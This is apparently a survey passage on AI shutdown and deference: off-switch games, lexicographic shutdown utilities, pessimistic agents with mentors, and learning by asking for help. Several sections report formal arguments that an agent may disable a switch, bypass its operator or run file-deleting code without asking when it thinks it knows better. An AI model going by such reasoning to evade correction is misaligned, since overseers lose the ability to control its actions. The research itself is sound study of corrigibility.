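People sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the ratio is. Waiting is then worth (1 − e)p − 5e(1 − p), which is more than the value of running the process at once if

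5(1 − p)(1 − e) > ep.

An agent that gives safety a probability of 0.9 should still wait for its operator if the operator errs in fewer than about 36% of cases. At a probability of 0.99, the limit is about 5%, and an agent that is certain of safety should wait only for an operator who never errs. Not waiting is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent with a badly chosen prior would use the same reasoning to ignore a competent operator.

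The game also assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it has other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. In its main example, an assistant has code that deletes files. The person knows the computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

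| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should block the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person should sometimes bypass that person.

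Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and never waiting is optimal if the agent knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the agent send a short message can also make it wait less, but always waiting is optimal if the agent can report everything it has observed.

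In these games, bypassing the person helps them, because the payoffs measure what they want. It becomes dangerous when the payoffs leave out something the person cares about, which Garber and colleagues consider likely in practice. The results assume that asking does not reduce the payoff and that the game has only one round.

### Uncertainty, incomparable options and shutdown

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that a safe agent must be uncertain about what people want, allow for options that people cannot compare, and use non-Archimedean utilities, in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another.

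In their model, a person sends the agent a list of their choices between options. The agent uses the list to estimate the person's utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each option a best estimate and a margin of error. It then proposes an alternative to the status quo and either implements it, does nothing or defers to the person. The person may make mistakes, mostly when choosing between options of similar value.

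Deferring is always optimal for an uncertain agent if the person is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) first reported that deferring is never optimal if the person makes mistakes and the agent has no uncertainty. If messages carry a penalty, an agent without uncertainty does not defer even to a rational person. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent saw 30 noisy choices. An agent that used only a best estimate never deferred, while agents that approximated the full distribution sometimes did.

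The second requirement concerns how developers collect data. They often ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say they cannot compare them. Someone torn between two values may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. The agent treats this inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues would let people report that options are incomparable and have the agent learn several utility functions for each person. They prove that no other action is then better than deferring to a rational person. As with maximality, this result permits the agent to defer but does not always require it.

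Some critics think such agents should use sets of probabilities because they lack the information for precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that an agent with a single distribution can still learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. This deals with the person's indecision, but the agent still needs a prior over utility functions, and the model assumes that the person and the agent both know the correct prior.

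The third requirement concerns shutdown. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction, and each unfinished task is worth 1. A bonus of 10 would make it stop with five tasks left but not with twenty. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the agent could not choose between them. The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options by obedience first and by tasks only to break ties.

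When outcomes are uncertain, an agent with such a ranking would give up any amount of useful work for even a slightly higher probability of obedience. Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem for a rule against killing, which might stop an agent from ever driving a car. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid the problem, and they assume that people make no mistakes about whether they want a shutdown.

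Their weakest assumption is that the person and the agent have the same beliefs about the world. They concede that Garber and colleagues' work undermines the guarantee when those beliefs differ. An agent that meets something new will often have seen things the person has not, or the reverse, so the guarantee may fail where the agent most needs help.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that asks for help because it plans for the worst. The agent has a prior over world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its environment responds to its actions, and updates this prior by Bayes' rule. At each step, it lists its world-models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the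 listed models.

In the mixture case, suppose the agent has two models, "safe" with probability 0.9 and "unsafe" with probability 0.1, and β is 0.95. It needs both models to exceed β, so it plans for an unsafe mixture and refuses to run the process. If the mixture then passes one test strip, the probability of "safe" rises to 27/28, or about 0.964. The safe model alone now exceeds β, so the agent drops the unsafe model and runs the process. Unlike a maximin agent with the vacuous set, it can learn. However, it now ignores the remaining 3.6%, even if an unsafe mixture would destroy the plant, so β must be much closer to 1 when the stakes are high.

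A pessimistic agent working alone might refuse forever, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor that can act in its place. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action if the result exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

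Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches 0. They also prove a safety guarantee. Take an event that has never happened, such as an explosion at the plant. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a variant of that model in which all rewards fall to 0 forever once the event happens, and c is the variant's prior probability divided by w.

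Like the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, this variant cannot lose probability relative to the true model until the event happens. If β is high enough, the variant stays on the agent's list, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. A dogmatic agent has no way to correct its belief in hell, but here the mentor can refute the variant by causing the event first, if the event is harmless.

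The designers do not have to anticipate the event, but they must choose β. If w is one in a million and c is 1/100, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor choose many of the early actions could raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

Nobody can compute the agent's policy except with very simple model classes. The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true world-model is in the class. The performance results hold only in the limit and do not bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how many questions it asks. The safety guarantee covers useful events as well as harmful ones, so the agent may leave innovation to the mentor.

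However, the agent does more than imitate the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

### Asking without a prior over worlds

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe an agent that has no prior over world-models. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It never observes its payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. It tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. A small average risk is not enough, because an agent with a one-in-a-thousand risk per round has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

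The agent reuses the mentor's answers in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that applying the answer for one situation to another changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. They prove that even then, an agent must in general either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

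An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For such classes, there is an algorithm with which the agent asks questions in a share of rounds that approaches 0 as the number of rounds grows. The difference between the mentor's total probability of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's also approaches 0.

The agent now relies on the assumption about similarity for much of what a prior would have provided. The mixture case would violate this assumption if an unsafe batch were a catastrophe. The mentor would run a batch with a ratio of 2 and refuse one with a ratio of 2.001, and copying the first answer for the second batch would be disastrous however close the two ratios were. Plaut and colleagues require only that some numerical description of the situations satisfies the assumption, but the agent still needs a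 way to compare situations under that description. Ratios of 2.5 and 3 differ by 0.5 when the agent records x, but only by about 0.07 when it records 1/x.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments in which an action can permanently change what the agent faces next. The environment can have infinitely many states and is never reset. Total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. An agent that ruined its plant early would lose reward at every later step, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of steps. The result therefore covers the irreversible mistakes that the bounds of Kosoy and of Zhu and colleagues leave out, provided that the agent has a mentor and can transfer what it learns between similar states.

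### What asking requires

In all these models, the person or mentor answers before anything else happens. A real operator may be asleep or busy, and delay makes asking less valuable. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the process being safe and gains 0.5 by asking. If each hour of waiting reduces that gain by 0.1, the agent should run the process without asking when it expects to wait more than five hours. If the tank might overheat in the meantime, the agent has even less time to wait.

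A quick answer can also be wrong. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never stumble into a complicated disaster may still fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to one. Their mentor chooses actions, whereas the person in the off-switch game approves or blocks an action that the agent proposes. Judging a proposal is harder than choosing an action when the agent's plan is unlike anything the person would have done.

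The agent must also notice that it needs help. If it has no concept of residues, a case of unawareness, it calculates the value of asking as if residues did not exist. A mentor's earlier answers do not help if the agent's description of a batch leaves out residue, because a contaminated batch then looks the same as a clean one with the same ratio. A detector of unfamiliar inputs, such as a network that outputs credal sets, could prompt the agent to ask, though it might miss the residue too.

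Finally, the agent must have something safe to do while it waits. The off-switch game assigns a utility of 0 to being switched off, but the real value depends on what the agent was doing. Waiting, like Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo, protects the chemical plant if it is running safely but not if a fault is getting worse. Benavoli and colleagues compare shutting down an agent to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe if a qualified pilot is there to take over. If nobody can take over, the designers need to provide another safe state and make sure the agent can reach it from wherever it stops.
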